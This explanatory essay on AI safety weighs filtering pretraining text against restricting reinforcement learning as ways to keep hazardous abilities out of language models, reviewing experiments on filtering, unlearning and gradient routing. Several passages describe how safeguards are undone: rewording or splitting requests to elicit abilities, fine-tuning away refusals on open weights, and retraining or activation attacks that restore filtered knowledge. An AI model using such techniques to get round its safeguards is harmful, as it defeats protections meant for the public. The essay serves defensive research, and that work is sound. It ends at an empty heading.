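# Knowledge-bound and skill-bound hazards: when to filter an AI model's training text and when to change its reinforcement learning

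## How language models acquire abilities, and where developers can intervene

A large language model is a neural network (a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) that writes text by predicting what comes next. It gains its abilities through training rather than from hand-written rules. Training runs in several stages, each with different data, and some of the resulting abilities are dangerous if misused. Developers who want to keep a particular dangerous ability out of a model can intervene at several points. The two most relevant here are the text the model reads at the start of training and the tasks it practises near the end. One proposal is to remove text when the danger rests mainly on facts (a knowledge-bound hazard) and to restrict practice when it rests mainly on skill (a skill-bound hazard). Whether this works depends a good deal on what each stage of training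 contributes.

Two hazards serve as the standard examples.

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in software to gain unauthorised access or control. Security teams develop exploits to prove that a flaw needs fixing, and attackers develop them to break in.

Dual-use biology is knowledge and laboratory practice that serves medicine and public health but could also help someone spread disease on purpose. For instance, research on how viruses change guides vaccine design but could also interest a person who wants a more dangerous virus.

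### The training sequence

Most leading companies publish little about how they train their models, so the clearest example comes from a non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the institute released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, pretraining and the two short stages after it took about 47 of the 56 days from start to finish. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably do what a user asks.

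A developer can add sources to the pretraining data, repeat the good ones, or leave documents out. Developers can't really penalise content at this stage, because the training objective favours accurate prediction of whatever text is there. To discourage a topic, they have to drop the text or mask it, so that the model receives it as input but isn't trained to produce it. Both count as pretraining filtering. With trillions of tokens, nobody can be sure of having caught every relevant passage. Filtering can still work, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that it kept much sensitive biology out of the models studied.

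The next stage is shorter and uses selected data. Some developers call it annealing and others call it midtraining. The developer lowers the learning rate (the size of the adjustment that each batch of text makes to the weights) and shifts the mixture towards better or more specialised material. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the practice. The first-stage data for SmolLM2, a family of small open models, was 90% web text and 10% code. The annealing data was 24% code and 14% mathematics, and also included some synthetic textbooks. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the number used before it, and a further stage then trained the model to handle long documents.

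Midtraining matters to the proposal for two reasons. The first is that developers concentrate specialised text in this stage, so a filter that covers only the initial stage would miss much of it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered both. The second is that the text can demonstrate skills as well as convey information. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. A model can learn part of a procedure by reading worked examples, so a developer who wants to withhold practice in a skill has to consider those examples as well as reinforcement learning tasks.

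In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, with 7 billion weights, trained on about 2.27 million such examples, and roughly 90,000 of them (4%) came from three collections of safety prompts. At this stage, a developer can add examples of refusals and leave out answers that are wrong or off topic. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, ran test cases on code answers and discarded those that failed. Many of their example answers came from other companies' models, a form of distillation, in which one model learns by copying a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). So a model might still learn an ability from copied solutions even if its developer carefully kept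 that ability out of reinforcement learning.

Many developers then add preference tuning, in which the model sees a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and shifts towards the better one. This is the first stage with something like a penalty. The contrast between the two answers matters in itself. Ettinger and colleagues found that the average score of a development version of the 7-billion-weight model fell from 70.3 to 64.5 when they trained it to imitate the better answers alone, but rose to 72.9 when they trained it to prefer those same answers over much weaker ones.

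Reinforcement learning usually comes last. Here the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In Olmo 3 the model produces a group of $G$ attempts at one prompt, attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the size and direction of the update depend on the advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose a model tries a programming problem eight times and two attempts pass all the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each passing attempt an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, so training makes attempts like the passing ones more likely and attempts like the failing ones less likely. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ettinger and colleagues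 discarded such groups of attempts. Before training the smaller model, they also removed any problem it already solved more than 62.5% of the time.

In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses which tasks the model practises on (task selection) and which answers score well (reward design). Olmo 3's reasoning models practised on about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. A person could audit that many prompts, but not the trillions of tokens in the pretraining text. For mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer; for code, it runs tests; for open conversation, another language model gives a mark between 0 and 1. Other developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, trained on their verdicts, supplies the reward (*Language Models that Think,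 Chat Better*, 2025).

Given how language models learn, I don't think task selection and reward design are interchangeable ways to keep an ability out.

A low score for a behaviour only has an effect if the model sometimes produces that behaviour. The model then learns to produce it less often, but may well keep the underlying ability. If developers instead leave out the tasks that exercise the ability, the model never gets that practice.

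Researchers disagree about how much practice adds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", arguing that it cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. During reinforcement learning, the smaller Olmo 3 model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 28.3 to 41.6, while its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 24.7 to 23.7. This is rough evidence that practice improves skills but has little effect on factual recall, although the model had practised on instructions closely related to IFBench's, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, rose by three points.

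### Absent, refused or blocked

When a chatbot gives no useful answer to a dangerous request, the user cannot tell why. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but refuse to use it, or a separate program may have blocked its answer. In the second key update to the first *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) discuss all three as distinct safeguards, and they fail in different ways.

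Pretraining filtering, task selection and, less certainly, reward design can be called exclusion levers, because they aim to keep a model from acquiring an ability at all. Exclusion fails if the unwanted material gets into training anyway, or if someone teaches the model afterwards. It also withholds the ability from every user, whatever their purpose. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding ability, which is commercially valuable but also useful for attacks.

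Models learn to refuse requests mostly through supervised fine-tuning and human feedback. Refusal can be more selective than filtering training text, since the model can help with a harmless version of a request and decline a harmful one. But the model still has the underlying ability, and people keep finding ways to reach it, such as rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Bringing out a model's latent ability is called elicitation.

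Blocking happens outside the model. Classifiers screen inputs and outputs, monitors look for suspicious patterns of use, and staff can close accounts. These measures don't change what the model can do, and determined attackers get past some of them.

The three differ in what happens when someone has the model's weights and a modest budget for further training. That person can run the model without the outside filters immediately, and can train away its refusals soon after. If the model lacks an ability, they have to teach it, and the amount of further training this takes is the model's tamper resistance.

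Unlearning shows why the distinction is needed. Unlearning techniques are applied after the main training and are meant to delete a specific ability from the model. The aim is absence, but the result is often more like refusal. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these methods struggle to change a model's internal representations of knowledge deeply enough to prevent recovery.

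### Who holds the weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and alter. O'Brien and colleagues call this freedom to modify the defining challenge for the safety of such models. The developer's filters don't come with the weights, and nobody can monitor how people use the model or recall it if a problem appears. Training the model to refuse helps only against people who don't alter it. O'Brien and colleagues write that, before their own experiments, other researchers could consistently undo the available tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. People have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. Of the three aims, then, only absence has much chance of surviving release.

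Someone who steals a private model's weights can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it, just as someone who downloads openly released weights can. The company may not know about the theft.

A company that offers its model as a closed service has much more control over misuse than one that publishes the weights. It keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send requests, so it can screen and log every exchange and update a filter the day after somebody finds a way around it. It can also allow a vetted security firm more than an anonymous user, whereas leaving an ability out of the model denies it to everyone. The company can therefore reasonably rely on refusal and blocking, and keep abilities in the model that would be reckless to publish. Leaving an ability out still has some value, in case the filters miss something or someone steals the weights.

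### Measuring a dangerous ability with harmless questions

To test directly whether these interventions have removed a dangerous ability, somebody would have to write down the dangerous material, and a public test would then spread it. Researchers therefore mostly use proxy benchmarks, which test harmless knowledge or tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. They reason that a model that fails on the prerequisites is unlikely to manage the dangerous tasks that build on them.

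The best-known example is WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its multiple-choice questions test the harmless prerequisites of weapons knowledge. Subject experts wrote the biology questions, which have four options each and cover six topics, including virology and the viral vectors researchers use to deliver genes. Because the test is public and a computer can mark it, different groups can compare their safeguards on the same questions.

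However, its format makes some answers easier to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, where random guessing would score 25%. They therefore used two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that at least one of three other language models failed to guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options side by side.

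Even a repaired version of the biology test measures factual knowledge. A real attempt to cause harm might also require reading images, using tools or completing a long task, which multiple-choice questions do not test. A low score is therefore decent evidence that a model lacks the facts, but much weaker evidence that it lacks skills it would have to learn by doing.

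## What makes a hazard knowledge-bound or skill-bound

To choose between filtering a model's training text and changing its reinforcement learning, a developer needs to know whether the hazard depends mainly on facts or on skill, which a multiple-choice quiz can't determine.

For example, one burglar might have a safe's combination on a slip of paper, while another has spent years learning to open safes by feel. Burning the paper stops the burglar who relies on it, but not the other. Both would steal the same jewels, so the size of the harm doesn't show which precaution would work.

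### Two tests

The removal test compares a model with the one its developer would have got by removing a small, identifiable set of documents from the training text and changing nothing else. If performance on the dangerous task collapses without those documents, the hazard is knowledge-bound for that model.

The practice test compares the model with one that has had more practice, with feedback, on relevant tasks but has read no extra text about the hazard. If the model with more practice performs much better, the hazard is skill-bound.

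In symbols, let $P(D, T)$ be the success rate of a model that has read the documents $D$ and practised on the tasks $T$. Let $H$ be the hazard-specific documents and $R$ the extra practice tasks. The tests measure two differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{removal}} = P(D, T) - P(D \setminus H,\ T)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{practice}} = P(D,\ T \cup R) - P(D, T)$$

A hazard is knowledge-bound if $\Delta_{\text{removal}}$ is large and $\Delta_{\text{practice}}$ is small, and skill-bound if the reverse is true. If both are large, the hazard is mixed.

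Few people have done a proper removal test because it needs a second training run. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same design on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the sensitive biology. To keep the amount of science roughly constant, they filled the gaps left by filtering in one version with documents that a keyword list had flagged but a trained classifier had then cleared. They also trained long enough for the unfiltered model to answer half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. If the unfiltered model hadn't learned the material, comparing the models couldn't show whether filtering removes that knowledge.

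"Small" here is relative to a very large corpus. The stricter of their filters removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, deliberately more than necessary. Identifying the right documents is harder, because research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). So if the capability remains after filtering, either the hazard isn't knowledge-bound or the filter missed the documents that mattered.

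The practice test can mislead in two ways. A model that experiments on a piece of software will learn facts about that software from the error messages, so some of its apparent gain in skill may be new knowledge. The test could also suggest that practice doesn't help with a hazard when the model was just too weak to succeed even once. Olmo 3 learned nothing from a problem when every attempt failed, so a model might show no improvement where a slightly better one would have improved quickly.

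The choice of measure can also predetermine the result. A quiz on facts will make almost any subject look knowledge-bound, because the filter removes the facts it tests, while an exercise that supplies every relevant document in the prompt will make the same subject look skill-bound. Ideally, both tests would use the whole dangerous task, or a harmless task with the same mixture of facts and steps.

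### Knowing that and knowing how

The distinction between knowledge-bound and skill-bound hazards resembles one Gilbert Ryle drew in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. A person can recite the rules of chess and still play badly. Ryle also argued that know-how can't consist of consulting truths before acting. Consulting a truth is something a person can do well or badly, so doing it well would require consulting a further truth, and so on without end.

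Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagreed in *Knowing How* (2001). They argued that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way for them to ride. The rider knows this fact under what Stanley and Williamson call a practical mode of presentation, which roughly means thinking of the movement as something to do rather than seeing it in a diagram. They also separated know-how from ability, since a master pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play but can no longer do it.

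If they are right, skill is a kind of factual knowledge, and a text filter might work on skills as well. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes much the same argument about engineering. Writing Python code takes knowledge of the language's syntax, and writing a recursive function (one that calls itself) takes knowledge of certain patterns. The post suggests that developers could remove this information just as they would remove more obviously factual information.

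Another LessWrong post, *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs*, sorts the things a developer might want to remove from a model into facts and tendencies. A commenter proposes adding "algorithms for doing things", because GPT-4's coding ability isn't just a list of facts, yet the commenter thinks it seems possible to remove.

The removal and practice tests don't depend on who is right, because they concern where an ability comes from in training and what would take it away. Programming would still be skill-bound even if all of a model's programming ability were information stored in its weights, because the model gathered that information from millions of files, no small set of them accounts for it, and practice adds more. An unusual recipe might exist in a single document and work only if the cook follows the steps in their exact order. Ryle would call the cook's competence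 know-how, but the recipe is knowledge-bound because a model that has never read the document will probably fail at the dish.

For safety purposes, ability matters more than know-how. Stanley and Williamson's pianist still knows how to play after losing her arms, but she is no longer able to. Similarly, a model without access to a computer may know how to test a program but be unable to run one until its owner gives it access, which the owner can do in an afternoon.

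### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Neither class covers propensities, which are things a model tends to do rather than things it can do. The usual example is toxicity, meaning insulting or hateful language, and another is a readiness to attempt harmful requests. Filtering has worked much less well against propensities than against hazardous biology knowledge, so pooling the two kinds of experiment obscures whether filtering works.

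O'Brien and colleagues had to explain why filtering protected models in some studies but not in others. Their own filtered models largely lacked knowledge of sensitive biology, even under attack, and Lee and colleagues had reached similar conclusions by distilling much smaller models. But Maini and colleagues and, separately, Kenneth Li and colleagues had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, then trained the models to behave safely. Those models were sometimes easier to trick with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of Maini's models, they found that filtering gave no consistent protection against further training, and that the filtered models were also vulnerable to prompts packed with examples of the unwanted behaviour.

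The teams that filtered toxic text speculated that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true only of propensities, which a model can display without precise knowledge. They suggest that scientific and engineering facts are different because they are precise and come from only a small subset of the training documents. If they are right, filtering could keep a model robustly ignorant of those facts even though it fails to make a model polite.

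They call this speculation, and they devised it to fit results they already had, so those results don't count as a test of it. It is still plausible. A model can be rude with ordinary vocabulary and no rare information, and an attempt at toxicity is itself harmful. But a model that agrees to help with dangerous biology without knowing the answer will mostly produce nonsense.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats this contrast and describes the evidence as emerging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a wider set of experiments. It adds that filtering seems to build durable safeguards when it covers an entire science or engineering domain, but has not done so for more niche science topics. If precise facts from few documents were the easy case for filtering, one would expect it to work better on the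 niche topics.

One possible explanation is that when a filter removes only a narrow topic, a model can piece that topic together from the related material left in, whereas a filter that covers the whole domain removes that material too. If so, the number of documents that support a fact grows with everything else the model knows and how well it can reason from that knowledge.

A developer may filter knowledge because of a worry about propensities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats filtering against dangerous capabilities and filtering against misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as related but separate projects. One suggestion for filtering against misalignment is to cut back on stories about misaligned AI, in case models imitate them. Another is to leave out information about how researchers test and monitor models.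 This second filter would be an ordinary knowledge filter, meant to make a bad propensity less dangerous if it appears anyway.

The hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues doesn't cover skills. A skill resembles a propensity in that its origins are spread thinly over many documents in the training text, but it also resembles factual knowledge in that a near miss is often useless. An exploit that almost works, for example, gives an attacker nothing. The failures of filtering with toxic text and its successes with biology are therefore both weak evidence about whether it would work for hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an open question, because offensive hacking is so closely intertwined with defensive security.

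### The proposal as an argument

Nobody seems to have set out the whole proposal in one place, so the argument below is reconstructed from parts that several authors have defended.

1. Factual hazards rest on few documents, and developers can find them.
2. Developers can remove those documents at an acceptable cost.
3. The model cannot get the facts in any other way.
4. Procedural hazards come from practice more than from text.
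5. Developers can separate hazardous practice from useful practice.

*Conclusion:* developers should filter text to exclude knowledge-bound hazards, and should choose tasks and rewards to exclude skill-bound ones.

Premises 1 to 3 support filtering, and premises 4 and 5 support restricting practice, so either half of the proposal could be right even if the other is wrong. A single false premise would seriously weaken the half it supports.

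O'Brien and colleagues suspect something close to premise 1 about scientific facts. The LessWrong post *On excluding dangerous information from training* makes an earlier argument for premise 2. It claims that dangerous information is narrow and self-contained, so a model without it should be about as capable in other respects.

The post takes nearly all its examples from hacking, even though hacking is the proposal's standard case of a skill-bound hazard. It recommends leaving out records of known software flaws, descriptions of attack methods and material on specialised tools. A commenter objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code, which other people would then put on the internet. The post's author replied that avoiding common flaws takes quite different knowledge from exploiting them, and that information about common flaws could stay in. That reply is reasonable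 for some of the material, but it doesn't settle whether a model that programs well and knows what a flaw looks like would need the rest to exploit it.

Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt. Data curation limits what a model knows, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that it doesn't prevent the model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it later. The model may also work out the missing facts itself. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) raises this possibility for models that have gone through unlearning, which might rebuild a removed ability by recombining harmless knowledge they still have. *On excluding dangerous information from training* had anticipated both routes, and judged that models capable of either were still some way off. Models with search tools have since become common, so its judgment about the first route is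 largely out of date.

The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) makes the clearest case for premise 4. Anthropic had just previewed Claude Mythos and withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The post guesses that this jump in ability came from giving a model serious reinforcement learning on attack and defence for the first time, rather than from a bigger model or a research breakthrough, as many people assumed. There is plenty of freely available software to practise on, and checking whether an attack succeeded is much easier than devising one, so the reward is easy to define. Mythos had also improved far more on cyber tasks than on most others, whereas a bigger pretraining run would normally raise scores more evenly.

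That last observation is suggestive, but the post was written without inside information and labels its whole argument highly speculative. If practice mostly brings out existing capacity, as the post suggests, then somebody else can supply the practice. The post predicts that existing open-weight models could probably reach a similar level within a year, given similar training. Leaving out the practice would then give poor protection once the weights were public, even though premise 4 would be true.

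Premise 5 may fail because useful practice builds the hazardous skill anyway, or because removing the hazardous practice weakens the useful skill. According to *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, ordinary software engineering gave the model enough ability to start learning from attack tasks, which suggests that the two kinds of practice overlap a good deal. Anthropic has tried to separate them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the company experimented with selectively reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training.

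### A small model of the two levers

The argument treats hazards as if each belonged to one class. A little arithmetic shows why this is too simple.

Suppose a dangerous task requires $m$ facts and $n$ steps. The model holds each fact with probability $a$ and carries out each step correctly with probability $s$. If a single missing fact or failed step ruins the attempt, and all of these are independent, then

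$$P(\text{success}) = a^m \times s^n$$

On a task with five facts and ten steps, a model with $a = 0.95$ and $s = 0.9$ has a $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ chance of having all the facts and a $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ chance of getting through all the steps, so its chance of doing both is about 27%. These values are invented, so only the comparisons between cases matter.

| Case | $a$ | $s$ | Chance of success |
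|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Filtered text | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| Restricted practice | 0.95 | 0.7 | 2.2% |
| Filtered text, then retrieval | 0.9 | 0.9 | 21% |
| Filtered text and restricted practice, then retrieval | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.7% |

Filtering the training text or changing the reinforcement learning would work well on its own for the original model. Cutting $a$ to 0.5 lowers the chance of success from 27% to about 1%, so the hazard passes the removal test. It also passes the practice test, because a model that performed every step perfectly would succeed 77% of the time. Since the hazard passes both tests, asking whether it is really about facts or about skill isn't very helpful.

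The other rows show what would help an attacker most. For the model with filtered text, perfect execution of every step would raise success only from 1.1% to 3.1%, while restoring the facts would bring it back to 27%. For the model with restricted practice, perfect knowledge would raise success only from 2.2% to 2.8%, while restoring the skill would bring it back to 27%. The same task is knowledge-bound for one model and skill-bound for the other, so a hazard's class depends on the model as well as the task.

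Whether a hazard is knowledge-bound or skill-bound also depends on the model's tools. In the fourth row, the filter works, but retrieval then raises $a$ to 0.9 and success returns to 21%, only six points below where it started. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use biological information placed in the prompt. Once a model can look things up, most of the remaining protection has to come from $s$, as the last row shows. A developer who classifies a hazard by testing a model without search may choose the wrong intervention if customers use the model with search.

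Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the five facts all appear in the same few documents, so that the model has learned either all of them or none. If the chance that it has learned them is still 0.5, success after filtering is $0.5 \times 0.35$, or about 17%, instead of 1.1%. The formula overstates the filter's effect in this case because it counts one gap in the model's knowledge as five separate obstacles.

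Steps are also rarely independent, and a model that notices a mistake can try again. Suppose it gets one more attempt at each step, with the same chance of success. A model with $s = 0.7$ then completes each step with probability $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$, slightly higher than the original model's chance on a single attempt. Overall success rises from 2.2% to about 30%, so one retry per step cancels the whole effect of restricting practice.

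Retrying after a failure matters most in software, where a failed step often shows up within seconds and takes almost no effort to repeat. In a laboratory, a mistake might take weeks to discover. Retrying also helps much less when a model lacks a fact, since the fact will usually still be missing on the second attempt unless the model can look it up or guess it.

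## What happens when the facts are filtered out of pretraining

The strongest evidence that filtering works comes from the 6.9-billion-weight models of O'Brien and colleagues. Their filter was mostly a list of words.

### A keyword list and a classifier

To build the list, they had a language model pick out the key terms in the 24,453 scientific documents that accompany the biology part of WMDP. Pretraining documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in without further review.

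In the full pipeline, a classifier then checks the documents the list has flagged. The classifier is a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It should keep a news story that happens to mention a pathogen twice and reject a technical paper about the pathogen. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model, because it processed only the flagged tenth of the corpus.

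However, both filtered versions used only the keyword list to filter the pretraining data, dropping every document it flagged (8.42% of the total), so the classifier did not contribute to the pretraining result. Only the weaker version used the classifier, and only on its midtraining data, where it reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

A filter this blunt removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' method caught 98% of hazardous documents (its recall), but that only 44% of the documents it caught were hazardous (its precision).

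On the version of WMDP that scores each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but still better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a technique applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on the multiple-choice version, and filtering lowered them slightly more on the other. The researchers also tested the filtered models on exam subjects other than biology, everyday common sense and reading comprehension, and found no loss.

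These results probably overstate the filter's effectiveness slightly. The keywords came from documents compiled for the same benchmark that supplied the test questions, so the filter and the test cover largely the same topics. A developer worried about a real hazard would have to write the keyword list without such a close guide to what matters.

### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether someone who downloads the weights could restore the missing knowledge. They trained each model on two passes through the 24,453 documents, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models resisted this training for the whole run, more than ten times as long as the best existing methods applied after training.

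When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on sensitive biology didn't change. Because unrelated text can undo suppression without supplying facts a model never learned, this is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

Directly altering the models' internal activity was a surprisingly effective attack. It raised their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when each answer appeared without the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models to guess better from the options.

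The researchers ran into a similar problem when they went beyond filtering and tried to teach the model falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the midtraining data. This often raised the filtered models' scores. Since the models couldn't have learned the correct answers from incorrect biology, the researchers think the text made them familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to exploit weaknesses in the questions. If so, a change of a few points on these tests, in either direction, may have little to do with dangerous knowledge.

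O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run several thousand more for very little money. They argue that the main obstacle would be getting good data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, so they estimate that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Material on a real hazard should also be harder to assemble than material on a harmless proxy.

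That argument is reasonable, but it partly conflicts with premise 1. If a hazard rests on only a few documents, there is less for the developer to remove but also less for the attacker to collect. The attacker still has to know which documents they are, and that may be the part that requires expertise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the damage it can do.

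They also caution that their attacks set only a lower bound on what a determined person could achieve. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retrained the same released models three times, in short runs of 293 updates. They found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or even reverse for reasons unrelated to the text that had been filtered out.

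### Filtering by token

A filter that works on whole documents can't remove one dangerous paragraph from an otherwise harmless chapter without removing the rest of the chapter too. Leaving the paragraph in can matter, even if it is short. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in otherwise English documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, the field closest to it. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A classifier labelled each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" might belong to virology or to computer security.

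They treated the medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still sees complete sentences and may learn some medicine from them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the word but has to learn from sentences with missing words.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford used what they call compute slowdown. Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into a model, and loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a given kind of text. Let $C$ be the compute spent on a filtered model and $L$ its loss on medical text. Let $C_0(L)$ be the compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

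$$S = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

At 1.8 billion weights, $S$ was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal.

These figures can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 5.5 times smaller, with 330 million weights. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with only about 21 million weights. The smallest model they trained had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a trend line well below that size. The finding that token removal works much better than document filtering is more reliable than the exact number.

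The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford then asked the models to write answers to medical questions that people commonly search for, and had another language model mark the answers. The token-filtered models were correct ten to twenty times less often than the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

### Storing hazardous knowledge where it can be deleted

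Every filter mislabels some text. Shilov and colleagues let the model read the hazardous text, but try to confine what it learns to a small set of weights that they can delete afterwards. The method builds on earlier work called gradient routing. (A gradient is the calculation of how each weight should change to improve the model's prediction.) It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer of the network for the hazardous subject.
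2. When the model reads text labelled hazardous, it uses all its weights, but the developer sets the gradients for the ordinary weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
3. When the model reads text that is confidently labelled harmless, the developer switches the reserved weights off. The rest of the network learns to manage without them.
4. Text without a confident label trains the whole network as usual.
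5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Deleting the reserved weights also removes much of what the model learned from hazardous text that the classifier missed. In the fourth step, this unlabelled text can change any weight, but once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, it mainly changes them because they respond most strongly to that subject.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets through by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, so in effect less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. With a filter, all of it would have leaked by definition, because a filter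 removes only labelled text.

They also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. At the same performance on other subjects, their model did worse on biology than models trained with either of two filters. One filter dropped only biology articles, and the other also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needs about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability.

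Unlike filtering, the method can produce models with and without the knowledge from one training run. A developer could keep a copy from before the deletion for vetted researchers and release the other copy to the public.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models, too. The model with the deleted weights and the model with the stricter filter each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model with the looser filter needed 85 million, and a model treated with a standard unlearning method needed 13 million.

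In a newer experiment, filtering was much easier to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, followed Rathi and Radford in using medicine as the unwanted subject, and trained models of up to 1.03 billion weights. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and then trained the filtered models further on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did.

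| Experiment | Weights in the model | Subject filtered out | Further training on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Sensitive biology | Resisted about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Caught up after 85–92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Caught up after 0.1 million tokens |

These results differ by a factor of about 3,000, which model size can't explain. The different measures probably explain much more of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next word of a medical article. A model can improve at that quickly by learning how such articles are written. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had also learned its medicine from educational web pages, not mainly from research articles, so it was easy to match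 on PubMed text. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on biology from Wikipedia, the same source as the test, and was harder to match.

So 100,000 tokens of medical articles are almost certainly too few to teach a model medicine. Still, the comparison shows that a figure for tamper resistance, such as "resists 300 million tokens", means very little unless we also know which model, attack and set of questions produced it.

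Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to make filtered models harder to retrain. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had removed, making the model worse at predicting them. For the largest model, this raised the retraining needed from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, about twenty times as much. The method worked where O'Brien and colleagues' false documents had failed, perhaps because it only makes the medical text less likely and doesn't train the model to produce anything specific in its place. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the retraining needed is still small, about 0.01% of the amount of text used in pretraining.

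### Can developers find the right documents?

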